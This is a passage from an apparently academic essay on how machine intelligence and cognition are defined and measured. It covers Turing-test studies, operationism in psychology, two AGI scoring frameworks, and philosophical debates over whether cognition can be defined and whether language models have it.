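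The models passed, but it is harder to say what the test measured. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by the style of the messages and the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Verdicts were unusually accurate when interrogators picked a witness as human for *not* knowing something. A machine in 1950 would have given itself away by failing a few sums and a chess problem, but a language model now must appear less capable than it is to pass as human.

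Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. More exactly, it measures how well a player matches the interrogator's expectations of people and not of AI, which would explain how a model can seem more human than a person. They deny that simple tricks account for the whole result, since a model had to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. This is a fair defence of the models' skill at imitation, but it does little to connect that skill with thinking.

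*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports a different result from an attempt to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, including the game between a man and a woman. Players had a warm-up and no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. That was an older model, so the two findings are compatible, but a model that passes a fifteen-minute test would not necessarily pass one that lasted an afternoon.

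Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass as one of the researchers in conversation with that person's friends and colleagues. The machine could draw on ten years of the researcher's private messages. When it competed against friends who were also impersonating the researcher, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance with so few rounds. The variant is interesting mainly because a machine could pass as human but fail to pass as a particular person.

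### Operationism in psychology

The differences between these games would matter a great deal if the game defined thinking. Bridgman equated a concept with its operations, and fifteen minutes of questions is a different operation from five, so in his view GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have passed tests of two different concepts. Psychologists had run into this problem long before it came up with language models.

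Some psychologists liked the idea of operational definitions even before Bridgman named it. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. In the 1930s his colleague S. S. Stevens promoted Bridgman's doctrine as a way to rid psychology of disputes that no experiment could settle. The doctrine suited the behaviourists, who wanted to study animals and people without guessing at what went on inside them. If a researcher defined a rat's hunger as the number of hours since its last meal, another laboratory could reproduce that condition exactly, even if its staff disagreed with the researcher about what rats feel.

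Strict operationism has the odd implication that two tests of "memory" can never disagree, because each test defines its own concept. Suppose a woman hears twenty words and can repeat six of them ten minutes later, but picks out eighteen when she sees them mixed in with others. Most people would say her memory looks poor on one test and good on the other, and would want to know why. A strict operationist would see nothing to explain, because repeating words and recognising them are separate concepts, and even waiting eleven minutes instead of ten would define another. Neither test can be a bad test of memory, since each measures its own concept perfectly.

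Experiments made this hard to accept. In 1950 Neal Miller and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, ate far more than normal rats when food was freely available but would not work as hard to get it. The damaged rats were hungrier than normal if hunger is defined by how much an animal eats, but less hungry if it is defined by how hard the animal works for food. A strict operationist would record these as unrelated facts about two concepts. Miller and his colleagues saw a puzzle worth investigating only because they took both to be measures of hunger.

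Few psychologists now hold the strict form of operationism, although most still call their procedures operational definitions. Bridgman himself complained in the 1950s that he had created a Frankenstein that had got away from him.

Psychologists remedied this by using several different measures and seeing whether they converge, as Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen proposed in 1956. One of their examples was the finding that people need to see an obscene word for longer than an ordinary one before they report it. They might be slower to perceive the word, or they might hesitate to say it aloud. The original procedure cannot separate these explanations, but a researcher can add a second in which people say an ordinary word when they see an obscene one, and the reverse. If the delay occurs when the obscene word is shown, the cause is probably in perception, whereas if it occurs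 when people have to say the obscene word, the cause is probably embarrassment.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned the idea into a general check by advising researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods. A written test of memory should agree more closely with a spoken test of memory than with a written test of patience. If the two written tests agree more closely, they are probably measuring how well people handle written tests.

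Relying on converging measures makes it harder to replace a question with a test. If several measures can indicate memory, and any one of them can give a wrong result, then memory is not identical to any of them. The researcher needs some idea of what memory is to decide which measures belong together and what to do when their results conflict.

### A score out of a hundred

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, and two recent frameworks do the same for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). People use the term for AI that is roughly as capable as a human in all areas, but they disagree about how close it is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and provides a way to score AI systems against that definition.

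They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on mental tests. The main tool behind it is factor analysis. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, but not especially well at rotating shapes in their heads, the method groups the vocabulary tests together as signs of one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten components and gave each a weight of 10%. The total is a simple sum:

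AGI score = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀, where each *s* lies between 0% and 10%.

Each component is divided into smaller abilities, each with its own weight. Reading and writing, for example, consists of recognising letters and words (1%), reading comprehension (3%), writing (3%) and English usage (3%). GPT-4 got 0, 2, 3 and 1, for a total of 6% out of 10%. It could write a decent essay but had trouble with the letters inside words, long documents and careful proofreading. GPT-5 got full marks on all four.

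At the lowest level, a grader decides whether the system has reached a threshold. To earn the 2% for common sense, a system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on a set about everyday morality. There is no partial credit, so a system that scores 84% on the physical questions earns none of the 2%. For science, a system needs top marks in American advanced school exams in physics, chemistry or biology. One subject earns 1% and any two earn 2%, the maximum, so a system can get full credit without knowing any chemistry.

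| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

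These figures are out of date. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still gives scores only for these two.

The total depends heavily on the weights. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means learning something new and keeping it. If that component made up half of the total and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 32%. If the components were multiplied instead of added, both models would score zero overall. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could reach 90% and still be badly impaired, so they rightly recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

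The framework specifies tasks and uses existing datasets mostly as evidence of whether a system can do them. Its designers expect people to grade systems by hand and sometimes reach different totals. This approach makes it harder for a company to get a high score by training for one fixed dataset. But operational definitions were attractive because different people would get the same answer, as two nurses with thermometers would, and two graders using this framework might not.

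Hendrycks and colleagues also treat their tests less strictly as definitions than their scoring suggests. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model with no long-term memory may reread enormous amounts of text each time, and a model that misremembers facts may search the web. They say that people who mistake these workarounds for genuine breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. A strict operationist could not make that complaint, since a system that passes the memory test would have memory by definition. The complaint makes sense only if passing a test is evidence of an ability that the system might still lack.

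### A profile against the human distribution

The second framework, from Google DeepMind, is set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also has ten items, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

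The proposed test compares a system with people on each faculty separately, with no total score and no pass mark. Researchers would first give the system several tasks for each faculty, in different formats, so that a quirk of one format does not decide the result. Psychologists use converging measures for the same reason. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results. Researchers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 adults take the reasoning tasks and the system beats 620 of them, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning.

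A comparison with real people is more informative than a threshold that somebody chose, but it can mislead when readers combine the faculties. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true only of each faculty separately. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would match only about one person in a thousand on all ten (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), because nearly everyone is above the median on at least one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but still well short of half. The problem almost disappears at the 99th percentile on every faculty, where the system would match about 90% of people on all ten even if the faculties were unrelated (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

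The paper contains three such profiles, but all are hypothetical. It states that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues treat workarounds differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. They assess what a system can accomplish, not how it does so, and would therefore test the whole product, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and that a system that can search the web will pass a test of historical memory without remembering anything. They propose considering each test separately and giving the human participants the same tools.

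They do not follow this policy everywhere. Their appendix defines reasoning, one of the ten faculties, as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences, and adds that "automatic pattern matching" would typically not count. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it reaches its conclusions. If Kambhampati is right that language models retrieve patterns, then a model could outperform 99% of people on every reasoning task and still not reason in the appendix's sense. For this faculty, the measurements do not settle the dispute they were supposed to replace.

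### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that current language models already have general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes the commentary's criterion, "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth, which a chess program lacks, means ability in many domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong rather than superficial performance in those domains. Paradigm cases determine how much of each is sufficient. The commentary argues for holding machines to the standard that people already apply to one another, which does not require perfection.

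This last point is reasonable. Many intelligent adults would fail parts of the Hendrycks test, and someone who can prove theorems but cannot sing in tune still has general intelligence. But with no list of required abilities and no thresholds, the criterion leaves a lot to judgment. Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at 57% and described a substantial gap before AGI. The two groups could agree about everything GPT-5 can do and still reach different verdicts, because a model that cannot store new memories fails a definition that requires all ten components but may pass one that requires enough of them.

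Salvaggio, a writer on technology, objects to the reasoning itself. The commentary relies on functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Turing offered this as a philosophical proposal about how to recognise thought, but Salvaggio argues that the AI industry has turned it into a design brief and builds systems to produce the signs functionalists look for. He considers it circular to judge a system by the tests that guided its construction. He prefers to say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, because "knows" suggests a humanlike process behind the result.

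Training a model to produce a sign of intelligence can break the link between that sign and intelligence, just as a pupil who has memorised the examiner's route may pass a driving test without being able to drive. Calling the argument circular is probably too strong, because its premises do not include the conclusion that the model is intelligent, and preparing pupils for a driving test does not make the test worthless. But the problem is serious for fluent, thoughtful-sounding prose, which developers reward directly when they train models on human ratings. Private test questions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a model can learn the general style that graders like without having seen the questions.

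The objection is much weaker where success doesn't depend on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The same is true of mathematics. The success of OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, three months after he wrote, did not depend on whether it sounded like a proof. He also describes a model's output as a reshuffling of language tied to the prompt, but it is difficult to see how the prompt could have contained the solution.

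Salvaggio's argument is stronger for tasks that have no such check. A lonely person may feel consoled by a chatbot and become more isolated, and a high score for general intelligence would not help anyone decide whether the chatbot had worked. But he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, and adds that others may describe it differently. He gives no way to find out whether a system has that state, while his opponents at least offer a criterion that a model could fail to meet.

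### General intelligence defined, cognition assumed

Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "cognitive versatility", Burnell and colleagues to "cognitive faculties" and the Nature commentary to "cognitive abilities". All three define general intelligence, or at least how to measure progress towards it, in terms of cognition. The two frameworks and the commentary's criterion all lack a general account of what makes an ability cognitive.

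The two papers draw the boundary of cognition in different places. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators, but they count speed as one of the ten components. Burnell and colleagues put control of a body or robot under generation and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also include taking in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, an ability no human has. Each decision relies on some idea of where cognition stops, which readers have to guess.

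The gap does no harm as long as people use the frameworks for their stated purpose. An engineer who wants to know what a model is bad at can use the profile without a theory of cognition, much as a doctor can use a thermometer without a theory of heat. Both groups borrowed their lists from research on humans, where someone giving a memory test can assume that the person has cognition to measure.

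For a language model, that question is open, and the scores don't settle it. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have cognition can accept GPT-5's 57% as genuine and take it to show how well a system without cognition can do on tests designed for people. On Byrne's broad definition, GPT-4 already had cognition when it scored 27%.

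## The case that no single definition is to be had

People who score language models for general intelligence assume that it is possible to say what makes an ability cognitive. Several philosophers doubt this. Some think nobody can define cognition given the current state of the science, and others think scientists would have no use for a definition.

### What a mark of the cognitive would be for

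Anyone can tell remembering, which is cognitive, from sneezing, which isn't. In *Why can’t we say what cognition is*, the philosopher Marco Facchin (2023) asks why philosophers still want a mark of the cognitive, a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for cognition. He finds that they give three reasons, and he turns each into a requirement for such a mark.

A definition of cognition would have to include everything that is cognitive and nothing else. Early AI researchers wanted computers to play checkers. If activities like that are the central cases, only some mammals and perhaps some computers have cognition. Many cognitive scientists have since become more interested in how bodies sense and move. If sensing and moving are the central cases, every multicellular animal has cognition, and arguably so do simple robots, plants and single-celled organisms.

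A mark would also have to show which research traditions are worth pursuing. Facchin uses "research tradition" to mean a group's shared assumptions, models and experimental methods. Cognitive science contains many such traditions. Its founders in the 1950s treated cognition as the manipulation of symbols, as in a digital computer. Connectionists later modelled it with networks of simple units, like those in today's language models. Others describe it as the changing state of a self-organising system that may include the body and its surroundings, or as a form of statistical prediction.

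Finally, a mark would have to settle which disciplines belong to cognitive science. If bacteria have cognition, psychologists should talk to microbiologists, and arranging that takes effort and money that could go elsewhere.

These requirements suit a technical term, such as "energy" in physics, but not the everyday word, as in "I woke up full of energy". But philosophers often defend a proposed condition by saying they cannot imagine cognition without it. Facchin points out that nobody would object to a theory of matter on those grounds, and that intuitions have misled people before, as when they took two different minerals for one and called it jade. He therefore asks separately whether a mark could capture the everyday notion of cognition and whether one could capture the scientific notion.

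### The everyday notion

Facchin doubts that there is one everyday notion. He cites a study in which Italian secondary-school students attributed mental abilities such as planning to androids more readily than Japanese students did, and a Swiss survey in which 44% of people considered robots genuinely intelligent and 56% did not. This evidence is weaker than he suggests. Two people who mean the same thing by "intelligent" can disagree about robots if they believe different things about what robots can do, just as two people who agree on what "poisonous" means can disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous.

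His next argument, which does not depend on surveys, is about how concepts work. Necessary and sufficient conditions can define a triangle, but philosophers who have tried to define other ordinary concepts this way have usually met many counterexamples. Psychologists' theories of concepts suggest why. One theory holds that a person's concept of a bird is a summary of typical features, such as flying and singing, and another that it is a store of remembered birds. On both theories, people classify a new animal by its overall similarity to the summary or the remembered birds, so no single feature is necessary and a penguin can be a bird without flying. If the everyday concept of cognition works like this, no list of necessary conditions will match it.

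Even a perfect account of the everyday notion of cognition would be a poor guide to which research to pursue, and philosophers want a mark of cognition to provide that guidance. Everyday notions can group distinct processes together. Vision probably consists of at least two processes, though people think of it as one, and psychologists have divided memory into working memory, long-term memory and several other kinds.

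### The scientific notion

The traditions of cognitive science imply different definitions of cognition, and some of these exclude one another. Some researchers hold that cognition is, in an important sense, independent of the environment, while ecological psychologists hold that it essentially depends on the environment. Classical cognitive scientists think that cognition is computation, but enactivists deny this and tie cognition to the activity of a living organism. Cognition cannot both be computation and not be computation, however complicated it is, so Facchin rejects the view that every tradition has found part of the truth.

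One could join the definitions with "or", so that a process is cognitive if it meets any of them. Facchin considers this a pyrrhic victory at best, because the combined definition would endorse every tradition, admit every discipline and leave cognitive science unchanged.

Someone has to choose a definition, and evidence cannot settle the choice because the traditions disagree about what counts as evidence. Some researchers think that cognition requires internal representations (states that stand for something), and others deny it. Both groups agree that animals have internal states that track things in the world, but one group can describe such a state in a brain as a representation and the other can describe it as merely a link in a causal chain.

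Even famous arguments have failed to eliminate the traditions they attacked, though others might succeed. Behaviourism outlived Noam Chomsky's attack on it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a rigorous analysis of the limits of simple neural networks, but some researchers kept building neural networks anyway. Facchin is thankful that they did, and people who use language models have reason to be too, because those models are neural networks.

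Even if all researchers adopted one tradition, they might not agree on a single definition of cognition. Researchers in active inference, for example, model organisms as acting to confirm predictions of their own continued existence, but two groups of them have proposed different criteria for cognition. One group restricts cognition to creatures capable of a sophisticated kind of inference about what would happen if things were different, and the other extends it to all or almost all living things.

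The remaining option is to wait for the traditions to merge or for one of them to win. Facchin thinks either outcome is possible but unlikely. He adds that waiting is an odd strategy for someone who wants a mark, since a mark was meant to guide the science, and anyone content to wait must believe that the science will progress without one.

The argument depends on the traditions having a common subject. If one group is really describing how people parse sentences and another is describing how they catch a ball, both could be right. Facchin says researchers in these traditions at least publicly declare that they are explaining the same thing, but they could be mistaken, and Chalmers's test for verbal disputes might show that some of them are.

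Critics may also say that Facchin demands too much of a definition, since few scientific concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, for example, treats cognition as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Facchin replies that the people looking for a mark of cognition set this standard themselves, and that they cannot use a definition with a grey area to decide which traditions to pursue or which disciplines to include. He does not object to such definitions for other purposes, and one would be enough for someone who only wants to know how much a language model has in common with a person.

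### Biologists manage without a definition of life

Facchin says only that nobody can supply a mark of the cognitive while cognitive science is so divided. The philosopher Colin Allen, in *On (not) defining cognition* (2017), thinks that nothing important depends on having one. His main argument is an analogy with biology. Biologists have not agreed on a definition of life or on whether viruses are alive, but they study viruses with the techniques they use on cells, and nobody studies rocks that way. Marine mammalogists study both porpoises and polar bears. It makes sense to house these experts together because both animals have adapted to the sea, and nobody looks for a mark that all marine mammals share.

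Allen considers "cognition" an umbrella term of this kind. Scientists mostly test and model more specific capacities, such as learning, memory, problem solving and decision making. "Adaptive information processing" is good enough as a working definition to show newcomers what the field is about, much as "soft, yellow metal" was for people who began investigating gold. But it cannot settle disputed cases. For instance, plants respond to changes much more slowly than animals do, so whether they process information adaptively depends partly on the timescale a researcher chooses.

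An experiment from 1972 illustrates how Allen thinks scientists should extend such words to new cases. *Salmonella* bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals. Macnab and Koshland argued that a bacterium is too small to do this by comparing the concentrations on its two sides, and that it instead compares the present concentration with the one a moment ago. To test this, they raised the concentration everywhere at once, so that no direction was better than any other. The bacteria stopped tumbling and swam off in different directions, depending on which way each had just been moving. Macnab and Koshland called this a "memory" mechanism, in quotation marks. By 2008 other researchers were writing about memory in bacteria without the quotation marks, justifying the word by comparing the bacteria's dynamics with those of other systems that have memory.

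Allen welcomes this because it came from detailed work on mechanisms and not from a decision about words. Under his "relaxed pluralism", researchers may draw the boundary of cognition in different places, even when their verdicts on particular systems conflict, but they should justify a new use of the term by finding real connections with familiar cases. For example, the bees in a swarm settle on a nest site partly because supporters of one site inhibit supporters of another, and the same kind of model describes interactions among neurons. In a second example, people searched for resources in space and then searched their memories. The patchiness of the resources affected how long they persisted with the memory task, which suggests that the two kinds of search have something in common.

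The argument might start again over whether a bacterium or a machine really has memory. Allen discusses this objection using Otto, an imaginary man with a memory impairment who looks things up in a notebook he keeps. Philosophers have long argued about whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Allen would count it as progress if they asked instead whether the scientific models that explain an unimpaired person's memory also explain how Otto uses his notebook.

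This answer works well for memory, which psychologists have modelled in detail, but less well for the words that cause the most trouble with language models. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether the processes inside a model deserve names such as "understanding", "thinking" and "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others believe and want). Researchers disagree about some of these nearly as much as about cognition, and Chen and colleagues needed two families of accounts for understanding alone.

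### Pointing to a field, or dropping the word

In the collection by Bayne and colleagues, Heyes gives a similar reason for not worrying about the lack of a single definition. She thinks the word "cognition" serves "merely to gesture towards a domain of investigation", and that scientists rely on more precise terms in their research. In her view, cognition is, to a first approximation, what cognitive scientists study. Allen finds this kind of slogan inadequate, partly because cognitive scientists disagree about what to study. The slogan also doesn't help with language models, because cognitive scientists already study them, and it would imply that the models gained cognition when that study began.

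Suhler and Kavanagh, in *Does Cognitive Science Need a 'Mark of the Cognitive'?*, argue that broad concepts like cognition are valuable mainly for helping researchers make associations, and much less for sorting things or drawing deductions. A biologist who thinks of a bee swarm as cognitive might look for something like attention in it, which could be useful even if the label were wrong. They advise caution about spending much effort on a precise definition. Bayne is more optimistic about the search. He doubts that any single definition will cover every legitimate use of the word, but thinks researchers may still discover what is theoretically interesting about cognitive phenomena by looking for one.

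Ölveczky would like neuroscientists to consider dropping the word "cognition" because, he says, it implies a clear boundary where there is only a continuum, with whisking away a fly at one end and a pivotal chess move at the other. He suspects that people keep using the word partly out of habit and partly because they once used it to justify their superiority over other animals. He argues that neural circuits implement algorithms, so neuroscientists need a vocabulary that describes algorithms.

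Facchin would not accept that replacing "cognition" with a newly defined term is a way to find the mark of cognition. People who want a mark hope to discover what cognition is, and defining a new term is only a decision about how to use it. But specialists could often manage without the word "cognition". The researchers who trained a transformer to trace variables lose nothing if they leave it out of their report. Other people would still ask whether the machine thinks, and the name of an algorithm would not mean much to them.

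### Why the gap may matter more than in biology

The philosopher Mikio Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, agrees that scientists can do much of their work without a definition, but thinks the analogy with life overlooks two differences. The first is that biologists would go on studying viruses whatever they decided about life, whereas people use definitions of cognition to argue that some research should stop. For example, some have argued that because tool use is not cognitive, cognitive scientists should not model mechanisms outside the head. The second is that cognitive scientists disagree strongly about where cognition ends, and since the 1980s they have argued over plants, microbes, groups of people and notebooks. Public funders have limited money, and Akagi thinks they should not pay for research on plant cognition if there is no such thing.

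Allen could reply that this last inference is mistaken. The plant *Lavatera cretica* orients itself towards the sun even after clouds have hidden it for several days, and a study of how it does so would be just as interesting if nobody called it cognition. But Akagi has a point about how people behave. As long as they treat the word "cognition" as permission to do certain research, arguments about it will have consequences.

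Akagi also denies that "cognition" is ambiguous like "bank", because researchers who disagree about it often use the same experimental methods and believe they are arguing about one subject. Nor is the word merely vague like "cloudy", with researchers disagreeing only about where to draw the line on a single scale of notebooks, plants and people. One researcher may accept cognition in Otto's notebook and reject it in plants, while another does the reverse, and no single scale fits both.

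Researchers have also changed the concept in response to evidence, which Akagi regards as progress. Calling an emotion cognitive would have seemed strange in the 1920s. Researchers now routinely apply the word to emotion, perception and the control of movement, because they have found continuities between these and rational thought. An account of the concept could make explicit what they have learned. It could also help students who wonder why a course on cognition covers dreams and the dances of bees.

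Akagi therefore wants to explain experts' disagreement instead of ending it. Philosophers who propose a mark of the cognitive usually take sides in open disputes, and so mix what scientists know with guesses about what they will find. Akagi calls this approach sectarian and recommends an ecumenical one, which would separate the cases experts agree are cognitive, those they agree are not, and those they disagree about.

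### A definition with adjustable parts

Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, puts this proposal into practice. The method is easiest to see in the example of bravery. Suppose everyone in a community defines a brave action as one that is admirable and dangerous for the person doing it. Marilyn, an older woman, goes skydiving. Her friend Chandana finds this admirable and calls it brave, while her son Kasson finds it irresponsible and doesn't call it brave. They share a definition but interpret "admirable" differently.

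Akagi's definition of cognition has three parts that people can interpret differently. A process is cognitive if and only if it is a component of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances and manages the agent's behaviour. Herbert, a 1980s robot, moved around on its own, avoided obstacles and took unattended soda cans. Someone who counts anything with goals as an agent can say that Herbert has cognition. The philosophers Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison deny this because they think Herbert's apparent goals belong to its creators. Under every interpretation, a person's ability to recognise faces is cognitive and a rock's warming in the sun is not.

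Akagi's test cases do not include a language model. The coding agent that repairs an invoice program is therefore a useful new one:

| Condition | Interpretation, from strict to loose | Does the coding agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to an agent | Part of a living organism's body | No |
| | Reliably promotes a living organism's goals | Probably, as part of the developer's cognition |
| | Reliably promotes the goals of any system that has goals | Yes, if the software has goals |
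| Sensitive to circumstances | Represents them, in states whose meaning does not derive from other representations | Disputed |
| | Represents them | Probably |
| | Transforms information about them | Yes |
| Manages behaviour | Observable movement of a body | No |
| | The same, or a plant's turning towards a stimulus | No |
| | The same as the first, or movement like that of bacteria towards a chemical | No |

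Two of the results are surprising. On the middle interpretation of belonging to an agent, the cognition is the developer's, and the software is to the developer what the notebook is to Otto. And since the coding agent has no body to move, it has no behaviour on any of the interpretations in the table. Akagi's definition would therefore class it with the rock, as something that experts agree is not cognitive, when in fact they disagree about whether the coding agent is.

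The definition is easy to repair. Akagi gives these interpretations only as examples and allows any that scientists use, as long as there is independent evidence that they do. Researchers already talk about the behaviour of language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for instance, examines what kind of process drives it. Once editing a file counts as behaviour, whether the coding agent has cognition depends mainly on whether it has goals of its own and whether its internal states have meaning of their own. Those two questions are more precise than the original one, though Akagi's definition deliberately does not say which interpretations are correct.

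### What follows for language models

Facchin claims only that nobody can define cognition at present. He leaves open whether every system either definitely has cognition or definitely lacks it, so his argument does not show that there is no fact of the matter about whether a language model has it. People could not define gold before modern chemistry, but a ring was still either gold or not. Facchin does find it attractive to suppose that some systems are neither definitely cognitive nor definitely not, since this would explain why every proposed definition has failed. He adds that the youth of psychology would explain it equally well.

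Keller and Eisenmann think that cognition comes in degrees, which gives them more reason to expect borderline cases. But a property that comes in degrees can still have clear cases at both ends, so someone would have to show that language models fall in between.

Allen's pluralism makes it more natural to say that there are several facts about whether a model thinks. "The model thinks" could be true if it refers to the associative thinking that Gottlieb and colleagues describe, but false if it refers to reasoning. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from researchers who study animals, who have broadened the definition of cognition to make it less centred on humans. It attributes to them the thesis that cognition can emerge from many systems with different structures, if these are arranged appropriately. Most people in this debate could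 accept that thesis, because it leaves open which arrangements are appropriate.

Researchers can also follow Allen's advice and ask something narrower. *Representation in large language models* asks whether models work by processing internal representations or by memorisation and a kind of randomised table look-up. Answering this doesn't require a definition of cognition, but some of Facchin's difficulties remain, since representation is his main example of a topic on which each side can interpret the evidence its own way. Language models may be easier to study than brains here, because researchers can alter a chosen internal state and observe what changes in the output, as they did with the network trained on Othello. They would then know what the state does, even if they still disagreed about whether to call it a representation.

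Heyes's advice to say which sense one means still applies, but people can follow it and choose whichever sense gives the answer they want. A sceptic who requires a living body and an enthusiast who requires only information processing have both followed it, and neither has given the other a reason to reconsider. Allen's pluralism suggests comparing their choices by seeing which uses of the word lead to discoveries. If a psychologist's model of human forgetting also predicted which parts of a long document a language model would lose track of, that would be a good reason to speak of the language model's memory, and both the sceptic and the enthusiast could check the prediction.

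## Arguing about language models without a definition

Some writers think they can make progress on language models before anyone has settled what cognition is. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, say that their argument does not depend on a specific definition of cognition and that they will not develop one. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from ordinary remarks such as "Claude answered my question" and conclude that the models have beliefs, intentions and goals. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise two common ways of explaining away the apparent minds of language models, then defend ascribing mental states to them in a limited way.

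### "It's just a next-token predictor"

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he posted in February 2024, Aaronson called a common way of dismissing language models the religion of "Justaism". People say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. He objected that this reasoning confuses what AI will be able to do with whether it truly thinks. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation.

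Hussain and colleagues use Aaronson's label "Justaism" for arguments that dismiss LLM cognition without saying what capacity the models lack. They exempt critics who specify what is missing, such as those who document particular failures or distinguish manipulating symbols from grasping their meaning. They also mention a possible further variety, the claim that the models only reproduce memorised patterns. Its defenders often give no evidence of how much a model relies on memory, and do not explain why memory should be at odds with cognition when people also use it on reasoning tasks. Kambhampati supports his retrieval hypothesis with experiments, so it is not Justaism in this sense.

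Keller and Eisenmann take their comparison with evolution from Hussain and colleagues, who joke that if a simple objective ruled out cognition, people would be "just next-child producers". Hussain and colleagues admit that evolution had advantages that next-token prediction may lack, including a richer environment and competition for resources. But the comparison only has to show that a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

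A critic could answer that evolution never adjusted anyone's brain cell by cell, whereas training adjusts every weight in a language model. The paper's second comparison avoids this problem. According to several prominent theories of human cognition, the brain works largely by predicting its input and correcting its errors. If one of these theories is right, a simple predictive objective operates within a single human life. Scientists still argue about these theories, so this comparison is less secure than the one with evolution, but it is closer to what happens in a language model.

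Hussain and colleagues also suggest how learning to predict text could lead a model beyond knowing which words tend to follow which. People wrote most of the training text and had reasons for writing it, so a model could improve its predictions by representing what writers are trying to do. For example, a reader who realises that the writer of a letter wants a refund will predict the next line better than one who only knows common word sequences.

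Keller and Eisenmann add evidence from researchers who traced the internal activity of language models. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in, the network first identified the state as Texas and then used that to reach Austin. In other experiments, a model writing verse identified possible rhymes before it began the new line. In both cases the network was predicting the next token, and the tracing showed some of the steps in that prediction.

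It is hard to treat "it predicts the next token" and "it reasons" as rival explanations. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is a very general description that covers many tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be both a prediction and an exercise in logic. The mechanical explanation would make the one based on reasoning superfluous only if the two competed and the mechanical one were better. People accept that nerve cells and wishes can both explain why someone reached for a glass, so a critic who treats machines differently needs to explain why.

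Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy" is close to what Cappelen and Dever call the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful sceptic, who says that text prediction fully explains everything a language model does. They argue that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has simply assumed that models do not understand. This is too quick, because the sceptic could describe the model's behaviour neutrally, as producing certain words in certain circumstances, and claim to explain that.

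Grzankowski and colleagues have a better answer to this sceptic. "It predicts the next token" fits any output, so we cannot use it to tell in advance what a model will get right. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about its own experiments, in which three models trained in different ways responded differently. All three predict tokens, so that fact could not explain the difference. The study also does without a definition of cognition by making claims only about how models react.

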